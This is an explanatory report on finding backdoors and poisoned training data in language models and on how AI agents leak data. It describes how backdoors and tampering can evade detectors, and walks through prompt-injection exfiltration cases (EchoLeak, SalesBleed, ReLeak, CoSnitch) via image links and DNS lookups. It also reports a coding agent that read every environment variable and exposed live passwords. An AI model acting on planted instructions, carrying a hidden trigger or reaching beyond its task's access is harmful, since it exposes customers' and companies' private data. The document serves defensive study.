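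The protocol was tested on fine-tuning, using four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. With 10% of a batch poisoned, checking only the last layer gave a clear signal on three of the models. On the fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, the signal appeared only when 50% of the batch was poisoned, even though the 10% attack worked best on this model, making it refuse 56% of harmless requests that contained the trigger. Checking a few more layers made the 10% attack detectable on this model too. The results show how much further apart the weights were than in honest runs, but don't include recall or a false positive rate.

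A check took as little as a third as long as a training step, and an auditor can check steps at random. Checking 1% of steps would add about 0.3% to the training time. If a trainer tampered with 250 separate steps, the auditor would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰) of catching at least one, provided each check is reliable. Nobody has tested this in pretraining, where one swapped document in a batch of thousands would change the weights far less than 10% poison does. The auditor also needs the same hardware as the trainer, and the method does not suit LoRA, which usually does not update the last layer. Tampering confined to the unchecked layers would go undetected.

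The protocol can only show that the trainer used the declared data. If the declared corpus contains 250 poisoned web pages, an honest trainer and an honest auditor compute the same update from them, and the step passes. The check is therefore useful mainly alongside data screening, as evidence that the model learned from the screened data. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) shows that compromised training software can also make the training data differ from the data the developer scanned.

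### Microsoft's scanner

Testers have to look for poison in the declared data by testing the checkpoint, usually without knowing the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to extract the trigger from the model.

This method exploits the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. When the researchers gave such a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, it often wrote out a complete poisoned example, including the trigger. In tests on 12 versions of one small model, the output matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones.

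The scanner also relies on changes inside the model when the trigger is present. Attention determines how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw on one another, while the tokens of the user's request hardly draw on the trigger. The output also becomes more predictable because the model has switched to the attacker's narrower range of answers.

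The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

A scan starts by generating 510 texts with different sampling settings. Software collects the fragments that recur in them and cuts these into candidate strings of two, five or ten tokens. It then places each candidate in front of ordinary requests and scores the effect on attention, predictability and the choice of words. For a candidate of X tokens in an input of N tokens, the attention score is proportional to

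Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ / (X(N − X))

where Āᵢⱼ is the average attention from token i of the request to token j of the candidate. A low value is suspicious. The scanner then compares the model's answers with and without the best candidates.

Microsoft ran the scanner on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. AI News reports that it flagged none of 13 clean models and found working triggers for most of the models backdoored to write insecure code. Thirteen is a small sample, though, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

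Microsoft lists several limits. The scanner needs the model's weights, so an outsider cannot use it on a model available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss triggers that someone planted to identify a model.

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) independently tested the released scanner on four models with a trigger string, and the scanner flagged two. It flagged none of 18 models whose poisoned behaviour depended on the type of request instead of a string. Their median score was 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 for eight clean models. The text extracted from all 18 models did contain fragments of the planted content, so it may still be useful to a human reader.

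*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a simpler test of the memorisation step, on a backdoor that responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 short, unprompted samples was related to it.

### ToxScreen and the search for triggers

Recognising a known trigger is much easier than finding an unknown one. *LLM Forensics* used internal features of language-switching models such as Gaperon to separate prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers knew the trigger in advance.

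*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to measure how well a defender can recover the trigger. When the trigger is present, some models stop refusing harmful requests, some label harmful requests as safe, and others become negative, either in general or about one person. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean version of the model, and does not know the trigger or whether there is one.

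The most successful method was a simple search. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often each one produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

These figures overstate what a defender could do, because the researchers included the real trigger among the candidates and inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. A defender could find a one-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary, but testing even 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts requires 3.6 million responses. For a two-token trigger, the same search would cover 576 million ordered pairs and require about 86 billion responses.

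Methods that use gradients to build a trigger token by token avoid this explosion, but they never recovered the planted trigger. They found generic jailbreaks instead, which work without any backdoor.

Jailbreaks also cause false alarms in the simple search. In one backdoored Llama model, the median random token made it comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model that was supposed to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's top ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model so easy to jailbreak is suspicious even if the defender never finds the trigger.

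They also tested a way to tell triggers from jailbreaks. Let B be the strength of the model's internal refusal signal, θ its weights and x its input. The mixed second derivative ∂²B/∂θ∂x describes how a change in the input alters the signal's dependence on the weights, and σ₁ is its largest singular value. For a candidate string c, they computed

ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

Real triggers reduced σ₁ more than most jailbreaks did. Keeping only candidates with ρ of at most 0.80 removed most false leads and almost no real triggers.

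Some triggers are ideas instead of strings. Hughes and colleagues trained models with backdoors triggered by various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and in one model the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor up to 97% of the time. A defender might therefore find such a backdoor by testing one example from each of many categories. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to the idea that triggers it. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

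### Comparing a model with its predecessor

A developer who fine-tunes a model still has the original, and comparing the two may reveal what the model learned from fine-tuning. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several methods that look for differences in weights, activations or outputs.

Their best method subtracts the original weights from the new ones in the matrices that write each layer's results into the model's activations:

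ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(original)

A singular value decomposition, which GradSentry also uses, then finds the main directions of the change. Another matrix, the J++-lens, estimates how a push in each direction would affect the model's final output. This turns each direction into a ranked list of words. If fine-tuning taught the model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top.

The researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They trained one backdoor in two ways, which gave six models, and then made a second version of each model that avoids the telltale words on ordinary prompts. In 11 of these 12 settings, the method ranked a word that names the hidden behaviour in its top ten out of 72,558 words.

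Comparing the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text is simpler and worked about as well on the unmodified backdoors. But the two approaches miss different cases. The table shows the best rank of a whale-related word for several versions of the whale backdoor.

| Version of the backdoor | Comparing weights | Comparing outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids whale words on ordinary prompts | 1 | 8,582 |
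| Internal units reordered and rescaled | 101 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning changed only the matrices that read activations | 261 | 1 |

An auditor should therefore run both comparisons, although an attacker might combine the evasions.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. These controls showed that one apparent success was false. For one version of a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, refusal words ranked just as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The method had detected that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, which harmless safety training would also do.

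The scores depend on the researchers knowing which word to look for. A real auditor would have to read the lists and decide whether "whale" is a sign of an attack or of a legitimate project on marine biology. The poisoned examples also made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, and nobody has tested how well the method works with a smaller share. A developer could compare two checkpoints from a pretraining run in the same way, but nearly all of the difference between them would come from ordinary learning.

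Petrowitsch and colleagues used the same models for another test of the memorisation that Microsoft's scanner relies on. They sampled 2,000 texts from each model and ranked words by how much more often they appeared there than in the original model's texts. No trigger ranked higher than 2,950th. The test again simplified the scanner's first step, but one of the backdoors used the same trigger and fixed reply as Microsoft's own tests.

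### Localize-and-Detect

Sun and colleagues address attacks in which a type of request, rather than a trigger string, activates the behaviour. For example, an attacker might make a model mention Guatemala whenever someone asks for a short poem. Their method, Localize-and-Detect, needs only the outputs of the fine-tuned model and the original model, including the probabilities of the most likely next tokens.

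The auditor starts with 141 types of task and up to 30 prompts for each. The original model writes the beginning of an answer to each prompt, and both models then predict every token of that text. If p and q are the two models' probabilities for the next token and m is their average, the difference at that position is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Each task's score is the average of D over all positions and prompts, and the three highest-scoring tasks go on to the next stage.

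For each of these tasks, the auditor samples 90 answers each from the original and fine-tuned models and looks for a word or phrase that the original never used. The method flags the fine-tuned model if such a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of its answers. One fine-tuned model mentioned Guatemala in 87% of its verses, so the method would easily flag it once the auditor used the right task. The method missed another that used "Birds" in 92% of its verses, because the original model also wrote about birds.

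The test covered 216 poisoned models, half based on Llama-3.1-8B and half on Qwen2.5-7B. Each was trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones, so 1% to 4.8% of its training data was poisoned. The method identified the poisoned task in 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models. Many of the attacks it missed were weak. It identified the task in 45 of the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content at least 60% of the time.

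It also flagged one of 30 clean models, a false positive rate of about 3%. If one in 1,000 models in a public repository were poisoned and the method caught 85% of them, precision would be only about 2.5%, and investigators would have to check roughly 40 flagged models for each poisoned one. A company that checks only a few fine-tuned models a year could easily tolerate the same false positive rate.

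Narrowing the search to three tasks is essential. When Sun and colleagues looked for repeated phrases in all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and identified the right task in only 16 of the 108 Llama models. These errors occurred because ordinary fine-tuning also makes models repeat certain phrases, and searching more tasks makes finding such a phrase more likely.

But narrowing the search becomes harder as the legitimate training data gets more varied. With clean examples from 20 tasks, the method identified the poisoned task in 8 of 12 models. With 40 or 100 tasks, it did so in at most 2, though testing the top ten tasks instead of the top three raised this to 8.

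The attacker's task must also be among the 141 tasks on the method's list. When the researchers removed it from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean. An earlier attack that rotated among five names for the same thing also went undetected, because no single name appeared often enough.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that some classifiers can contain backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect, assuming that certain cryptographic problems are hard. In the paper's example, a bank pays a contractor to train a model that approves or rejects loans. A contractor who plants a backdoor in the model can then secretly sell customers a small change to their application that guarantees approval.

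One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The contractor adds a component to the model that checks each input for a valid signature and, if it finds one, overrides the normal answer. Without the key, the bank has no feasible way to find an application that the backdoor affects, no matter how many it tests. This method works for any classifier, but someone who inspects the weights might notice the extra component.

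Another construction hides a backdoor even from an examiner who has the weights and the training data. It applies to simple networks whose first layer is random numbers that training never changes. The contractor draws these numbers from a distribution with a secret direction, and adding that direction to any input flips the network's answer. Telling this distribution from ordinary random numbers is as hard as a well-known problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE would therefore fail to detect the backdoor unless they could also solve that problem.

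Both constructions require a malicious trainer, who can add components to the model or choose its random numbers. Someone who only plants web pages can't do either, because an honest developer controls the training. The proofs do not cover backdoors that a model learns from planted documents. Goldwasser and colleagues think that data poisoning would probably not be undetectable, because spectral methods can find it. Those methods often failed in later tests, so this is weak support, but their result does not rule out a reliable detector for poisoned data.

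The result matters more for anyone who outsources training. The contractor in the second construction can use exactly the data and algorithm the bank specified, so an auditor could repeat every step with the contractor's random numbers and find nothing wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together so that no single party controls them.

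## Tracing a bad behaviour back to the training examples behind it

When a test on a checkpoint turns up a bad output, the developer still has to find the data that caused it. Training data attribution ranks the training examples by how much each contributed to that output, so the developer can read the top of the list instead of the whole dataset.

### Influence functions

The most direct way to measure an example's contribution is to remove it, train the model again and see whether the bad output becomes less likely. Doing this for every example would take as many training runs as there are examples. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, showed how to estimate the result without retraining. If the dataset has n examples, removing example z changes the loss on the bad output b by about

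(1/n) ∇L(b)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(b) and ∇L(z) are the gradients of the loss on the bad output b and the training example z. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss on the whole dataset curves in each direction. An example scores highly if training on it would push the weights the same way as training on the bad output, especially in directions where the dataset loss curves little. A large positive score means that the bad output would be less likely without z.

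For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, these estimates closely matched the results Koh and Liang got when they removed examples and retrained. But the derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, which is not true of language models. The Hessian also has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it has 49 quintillion entries, and researchers have to approximate it.

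Scoring training examples one at a time also works poorly for poisoning. If an attacker plants 250 near-identical documents, removing one leaves 249, and the backdoor probably still works. Each document could score close to zero even though together they are the backdoor's only cause. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) raises this objection to influence functions.

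### Adding up gradient products over checkpoints

Their alternative, TracIn, estimates how much each example lowered the loss on the bad output during training. One step on example z with learning rate η moves the weights by −η∇L(z), which lowers the loss on b by about η∇L(b) · ∇L(z). Adding this up over every step would mean replaying the whole run, so the practical version uses a few saved checkpoints:

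score = Σ ηᵢ ∇L(z, wᵢ) · ∇L(b, wᵢ)

where wᵢ are the weights at checkpoint i. This version needs no Hessian, and it gives identical examples identical scores.

Suppose a model has only two weights, the learning rate is 0.1, and the bad output's gradient at the single checkpoint is (2, −1). A training example with gradient (1, −1) has a dot product of 3 with that gradient, so a step on it lowers the loss on the bad output by about 0.3. An example with gradient (−1, 1) raises that loss by the same amount, and one with (1, 2) has no effect. An example with gradient (10, 10) has the highest dot product, 10, because its gradient is long, even though it points in a rather different direction from the bad output's. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) describes the common remedy of comparing only directions, using cosine similarity. The (1, −1) example then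 scores 0.95 and the (10, 10) example 0.32.

To save compute, many users score only the last checkpoint. Pruthi and colleagues found on handwritten digits that scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step calculation than scores from the last one, because gradients become small once the loss has levelled off. A developer who keeps only the final weights can't score an earlier checkpoint.

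According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), the compute needed to score training examples by their gradients grows with the number of examples times the number of weights times the number of checkpoints. Computing an example's gradient takes about as much compute as training on it, so scoring a pretraining corpus at one checkpoint would take roughly as much as one pass of pretraining. Storing the gradients is also a problem, because one gradient for a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and 5,000 of them would fill 70 terabytes. Most methods for language models therefore compress the gradients or compute them only for the small set of weights that LoRA adds.

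### Representation gradient tracing

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients with respect to activations instead of weights. Its method, representation gradient tracing, describes each example by two sets of numbers from one layer. The activations at the last token of the prompt summarise the prompt, and the gradient at the first token of the answer indicates how the activations would have to change for the model to begin that answer. The method joins the two sets and ranks training examples by their cosine similarity to the bad output.

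The researchers fine-tuned three models on 5,000 ordinary request-answer pairs. They had poisoned 250 of these (5%) by putting the token "TY" in front of the request and changing the sentiment of the answer. The table shows how many of the 250 highest-ranked examples were poisoned when the investigation started from a bad output caused by the trigger.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
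|---|---|---|---|
| Representation gradient tracing | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| TracIn | 6.2% | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Influence functions | 5.8% | 4.8% | 4.2% |

Picking examples at random would give 5%, and none of the other weight-gradient methods in the comparison exceeded 8%. In a related test on a fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, the new method took 26 minutes, while a method that compresses weight gradients took 140 hours.

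The researchers give several reasons why weight gradients performed poorly. An example's gradient is averaged over the tokens of its answer, and short answers tend to have larger gradients, so a plain dot product favours them whatever they contain. The effect of one example is also spread thinly over billions of weights. And the poisoned examples were so similar to the clean ones that most of each gradient came from the ordinary task. When the team instead planted false facts, such as "Na" as the symbol for silver, the poisoned examples shared a subject, and 58% to 94% of TracIn's top ten results were correct, depending on the model and the false fact.

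Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, identify another cause, which is easier to fix. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the gradient of the usual loss is

∇L = (1 − p) ∇L(log-odds)

where the log-odds loss is −log(p/(1 − p)). Once a model has learned a token with 99% confidence, that token's gradient shrinks to 1% of its log-odds value, and the rest of the document drowns it out. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented facts and tried to find the documents that taught each one. In one test, a simple gradient product found 1% of the right documents. It found all of them after the researchers switched to the log-odds loss and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. They did not test backdoors, but a well-learned backdoor is just the sort of case in which the usual gradient would fade.

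The near-perfect results for representation gradient tracing also come from an easy test. The poisoned examples and the prompt under investigation all began with the same token, so a text search for "TY" would have found every poisoned example. Keyword search also did well in Yu and colleagues' tests, because the documents contained distinctive names. An investigator should probably try keyword search first and turn to attribution when the poisoned examples share no obvious string.

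### Choosing what to measure and what to change

Attribution methods often produce conflicting rankings of training examples, and approximation error is only part of the reason. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues, who also developed representation gradient tracing, argue that the methods often estimate different counterfactuals, meaning they answer different "what if" questions. The user has to decide which aspect of the output to measure, what change to make to a training example, and how the model would then be retrained. On a small image classifier, the team compared rankings based on the effect of a single training step with rankings based on the re-optimised model that influence functions assume. The two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04, where 1 means the same order.

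Their backdoor test shows how much the measured output matters. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, each with an explanation followed by a multiple-choice answer. In 500 poisoned examples, a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context and the answer was wrong. In another 500, the trigger appeared in a harmless context and the answer was right. The backdoor worked 80.9% of the time.

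Of the 250 examples TracIn ranked highest, 57% were poisoned when it measured the loss on the whole response, and 95% were poisoned when it measured only the model's score for the wrong answer letter. The attacker had changed only the answer letter and not the explanation, so the loss on the whole response mostly reflected text unrelated to the attack. The researchers then removed the 500 examples ranked highest by the answer-letter measure and retrained the model. The attack success rate fell to 5.3%, compared with 5.0% after removing exactly the poisoned examples.

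A developer could correct a suspicious example instead of removing it. To estimate the effect of replacing z with a corrected version z′, Koh and Liang's formula uses ∇L(z) − ∇L(z′) in place of ∇L(z). The ranking then depends on the correction as well as the original, and correcting an example may have a large effect even if removing it would have very little.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared deleting training examples with rewriting them for a different behaviour, a model's willingness to say that a question has no known answer. The researchers used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data for each of four models. Deleting those examples had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers changed the behaviour strongly in whichever direction the researchers chose, and more than rewriting random examples did.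 Deletion probably worked better on the backdoor because the poisoned examples were its only source, whereas a model can learn to admit ignorance from many sources. Neither study tested rewriting on a backdoor, although keeping the trigger and correcting the answer might teach the model to ignore the trigger.

### Tracing the loss of safety behaviour

Fine-tuning can make a model easier to jailbreak even when no training example looks harmful. Reddy and colleagues looked for the examples responsible with a lightweight form of gradient attribution that stores only 64 numbers per layer. They first tested it on models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They used the models' harmful answers to non-coding questions as the bad outputs to trace, and scored 6,000 insecure coding examples and 6,000 matching secure ones. The scores separated the two groups with an AUC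 of 0.865 on a Mistral model but only 0.604 on a Qwen model, which is not far above chance.

They then scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, against a collection of unsafe responses and removed the top 20%. The success rate of an automated jailbreak fell from 47.7% to 37% on a Qwen model, from 38% to 30% on Llama and from 48% to 41% on Olmo. Removing the same amount of data chosen by a language-model rater changed these rates by two points at most.

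This result is useful for general safety, but the filter would be an imprecise way to find planted data. It discarded about 188,000 examples, so if 250 of them had been poisoned, its precision would have been 0.13%. The discarded examples included a disproportionate number of Python error messages and arithmetic word problems, but Reddy and colleagues do not claim that these cause the loss of safety.

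### Finding and unlearning poisoned summaries

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, combine attribution with a repair. They study models that summarise documents, fine-tuned on data in which an attacker has altered some summaries to reverse the sentiment, add toxic language, change facts or introduce social bias. The defence has several steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the suspect data.
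2. Estimate each example's influence on 1,000 clean documents and keep the 20% with the largest effect in either direction.
3. Check those candidates for the four kinds of tampering, for instance by comparing the sentiment of the summary with that of the document.
4. Train in reverse on the flagged examples, raising their loss until the model unlearns them.

With 10% of the data poisoned, the top 20% contained 71% to 86% of the poisoned examples, depending on the model and the attack. If the top 20% contained 80% of the poison, about 40% of these candidates would be poisoned, so the checks must remove most of the clean ones to reach the reported precision of 86% to 96%. The reported recall of 84% to 94% is often higher than the share of poison that reached the checks, so it presumably counts only poison among the candidates. Recall over the whole dataset would then be roughly 60% to 80%.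 Spreading the poison evenly across levels of influence cut the reported recall from 90.4% to 73.8%.

Unlearning removed the bad behaviour in 85.3% of cases and barely affected the quality of normal summaries. It took 14 minutes, while retraining without the flagged examples took 18 minutes and removed the behaviour completely, so retraining looks like the better choice for small models. Unlearning saves more time on larger models, where it took about 8 minutes and retraining took several hours.

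### When there is no bad output to trace

Thota and Nilizadeh could rank training examples by their effect on clean documents because their attacks had no trigger, so the poisoned models misbehaved on ordinary documents, where anyone might notice. When a backdoor has an unknown trigger, defenders have no bad behaviour to trace back to the training examples.

In the science-question experiment, tracing worked well only when it started from a triggered prompt and the attacker's answer. The best method then scored 0.872 for the area under its precision–recall curve, where a random ranking scores about 0.1. No method scored above 0.309 with any other combination of prompt and answer that the researchers tried. A developer can write out a behaviour they fear, much as Reddy and colleagues used a ready-made set of unsafe responses, but they would be guessing at the behaviour and would still lack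 the trigger. Searching checkpoints for unknown triggers is not yet reliable enough to supply it.

### After a symptom appears

Attribution is much more useful once someone has seen the backdoor at work. Suppose the online shop is fine-tuning its support agent, and a tester sees a half-trained checkpoint email a customer's address to a stranger. The shop can pause the run, save the exact prompt and try it on earlier checkpoints. Examples used only after the leak first appeared cannot have caused it. If the leak is absent at one checkpoint and present at the next, the examples used between them most likely caused it, though earlier ones may have contributed. Scoring a million short examples would take about nine GPU-hours at the speed Reddy and colleagues reported.

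The shop should measure only the tokens that make the email a leak, such as the stranger's address, not the whole message. The ranking does not have to be perfect. In the science-question test, about 78 of the 500 poisoned examples remained after removal, too few to keep the backdoor working. A handful of confirmed examples may also reveal a shared supplier or phrase, which the shop can search for in the rest of its data.

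Some highly ranked examples may be clean. Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples can help a model connect a bad behaviour to its trigger, so a high score is a reason to inspect an example but does not prove that someone planted it. After removing or correcting the poisoned examples, the shop can resume training from a checkpoint that predates the leak and run the saved prompt again. If the agent no longer misbehaves, that backdoor is probably gone, but the test does not rule out a backdoor with a different trigger.

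## How sensitive data leaves an agent

An agent can leak data even if nobody has poisoned its training data. Whatever the cause, a detector can only catch a leak if it runs somewhere along the route the data takes out of the agent.

### Exit routes and where to watch them

The example in the table is the online shop's support agent, which we assume can also search the web, save files and keep notes between conversations.

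| Route | Example of a leak | What can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reply | The agent tells one customer another's address | The agent's software, before it displays the reply |
| Links and images in a reply | A web address in the reply contains a customer's details | The agent's software, and the browser or app that opens the address |
| Tool-call arguments | The agent emails a customer's record to a stranger | The software that runs the tool |
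| Search queries | The agent searches the web for a customer's name and address | The search tool and the search company |
| Domain-name lookups | The name of a website contains a customer's details | The name server that handles the lookup |
| Shared documents | The agent saves a record in a file that outsiders can open | The document service and its access log |
| Memory | The agent notes one customer's details and repeats them to another a week later | The software that stores the notes |

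The visible reply is the easiest to check, because the software has the whole text before anyone reads it. Images are harder to check. The browser fetches an image automatically, so private data written into the image's address leaves as soon as the reply is displayed. The agent makes no tool call, so the leak doesn't appear in a log of its tool calls. According to Zenity, a security company, Johann Rehberger demonstrated this route against a Bing agent in June 2023, and it was still in use more than two years later.

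When an agent sends an email or performs a search, the software that runs the tool has the complete arguments, including the message or search terms. Websites encrypt most of their traffic, so a network monitor can usually identify the site that receives a request but can't read the message or search terms unless the company decrypts its own traffic.

Before a computer connects to a site, it asks a name server for the numerical address that goes with the site's name. The name server can pass this domain-name lookup on to a server that the domain's owner runs. The owner then receives any data written into the name, even if a firewall blocks the connection that follows. A company that inspects only web requests would miss this leak, so it also has to log lookups.

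Data leaked through shared documents or memory may be saved one day and opened the next. Each step may look harmless, so a detector that examines one session at a time can miss the leak. Memory can also carry an attacker's instructions into later sessions. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* describes CoSnitch, a demonstration by the security company Varonis that planted such instructions in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The United Nations University reports that the instructions remained after password changes and a switch to another device. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2026, about eight months after Varonis reported it.

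### Leaks without an attacker

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding agent that could not find its configuration file while reviewing code, so it read all of the computer's environment variables instead and exposed live passwords. Environment variables are settings that programs on a computer share, and developers often keep passwords in them. The agent had read entire configuration files in ten sessions, and the secrets included production passwords and access tokens for a personnel system.

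Looking for a missing setting is sensible in a code review, but reading every setting to find it was a mistake. An agent can make a similar mistake by passing a tool more data than the task needs.

If the model runs on another company's servers, any passwords in a tool's result leave the computer with the next prompt, before the agent has written a reply or sent an email. They may also remain in the session's log. A detector that checks only outgoing messages would be too late to stop the leak, but software that masks passwords in tool results could prevent it.

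Detectors that look for prompt injection can't catch these leaks because they involve no injected instruction. A list of approved recipients may not catch them either. When the support agent shows one customer another's order, the recipient is allowed to receive messages from the shop, but not that order information.

Correcting an agent after it leaks data may not prevent another leak. Udinmwen's article describes agents as lacking institutional memory and ignoring past warnings. A fixed limit on which variables the agent's tools can read would apply whether or not the model retained the correction.

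Accidental leaks are probably more common than published cases suggest. Security companies benefit commercially from publicising the attacks they discover, but a company whose own agent has exposed its passwords has good reason to change them without telling anyone.

### Three conditions for theft

An accidental leak requires only private data and a way out. For an outsider to steal data through prompt injection, the agent must also read something the outsider wrote. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, sets out the three conditions:

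- The agent has access to private data.
- Text or images that an attacker controls can reach the model.
- The agent can communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry the data.

The support agent meets all three, with its customer database, the delivery company's tracking page and its email tool. Removing any one of them would block this kind of theft. Without the database, the agent would have little to leak, and without outside text, an outsider could not give it instructions. If it had no email or other exit, the agent might still obey an injected instruction but could not send the data out. Removing outside text may not stop a poisoned model, because its instructions can already be in the weights.

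The combination matters because each tool can look safe when reviewed separately. For example, a tool that reads customer records can look safe because it doesn't send anything, as can one that opens web pages but holds no secrets. Willison is particularly concerned about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to language models, because it encourages users to combine tools from different suppliers. No single supplier can then check the whole combination. Sometimes a single product provides the whole combination, such as GitHub's MCP server, which could read public posts by strangers, open private code and publish changes.

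Willison lists 17 products and services, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025, in which researchers reported such flaws. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. They had no reliable way to stop the model from following instructions in the text it read.

He also distrusts products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying. If each malicious email had an independent 5% chance of getting past a filter, the chance of at least one in 50 getting through would be 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and someone might notice the first few alarms, but one success can be enough to steal the data.

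### EchoLeak, SalesBleed and ReLeak

The best-known recent cases are all demonstrations by researchers, and the vendors have fixed all the vulnerabilities involved. The attacks are "zero-click", meaning the victim doesn't have to click on anything.

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search an employee's email, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs used an email from outside the company to make Copilot put private data in the address of an image. Microsoft had a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links, and a list of sites from which the page could load images, but the researchers got past all three. The data left through a Microsoft service on the permitted list, which passed the request on to an outside server.

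The researchers reported the flaw in January 2025 and published the details in June, after Microsoft had fixed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Aim Labs knew of no affected customers, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed there were none.

SalesBleed affected Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that Zenity's researchers submitted instructions through a public form for sales enquiries. When an agent later processed the enquiry, it sent out company names and deal sizes through domain-name lookups. Zenity reported the problem in June 2026, Salesforce completed the fix on 18 August, and Zenity published its findings on 24 September.

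A year earlier, after a demonstration called ForcedLeak, Salesforce had already stopped Agentforce agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses, as described in TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*. SalesBleed got around Salesforce's controls on web addresses.

Much the same happened with Copilot. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents three more zero-click attacks by the EchoLeak team, which now belongs to the security company Cato Networks. Each started with an email that the victim never had to open. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes the three exits:

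- **Images:** Microsoft's Bing service fetched an image whose address contained the data.
- **Generated files:** Copilot saved a document containing a link, and Microsoft's background software later processed the document and sent the data out.
- **Code:** Copilot ran code that sent data directly to an outside server, despite restrictions meant to cut it off from the network.

Monitoring the conversation isn't enough to catch leaks through the file route. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that, in the tests, the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if the employee never opened the document. The request came from Microsoft's servers, so a monitor on the employee's computer could not have detected it.

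Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code route on 17 September, the file route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November. When Cato published its findings on 3 December, it knew of no affected customers or real attacks.

*Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) has a headline about a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", but the "hackers" were Cato's researchers. The summary of Faisal's article says that Microsoft reported no affected customers, but the main text says only that Cato said it knew of none.

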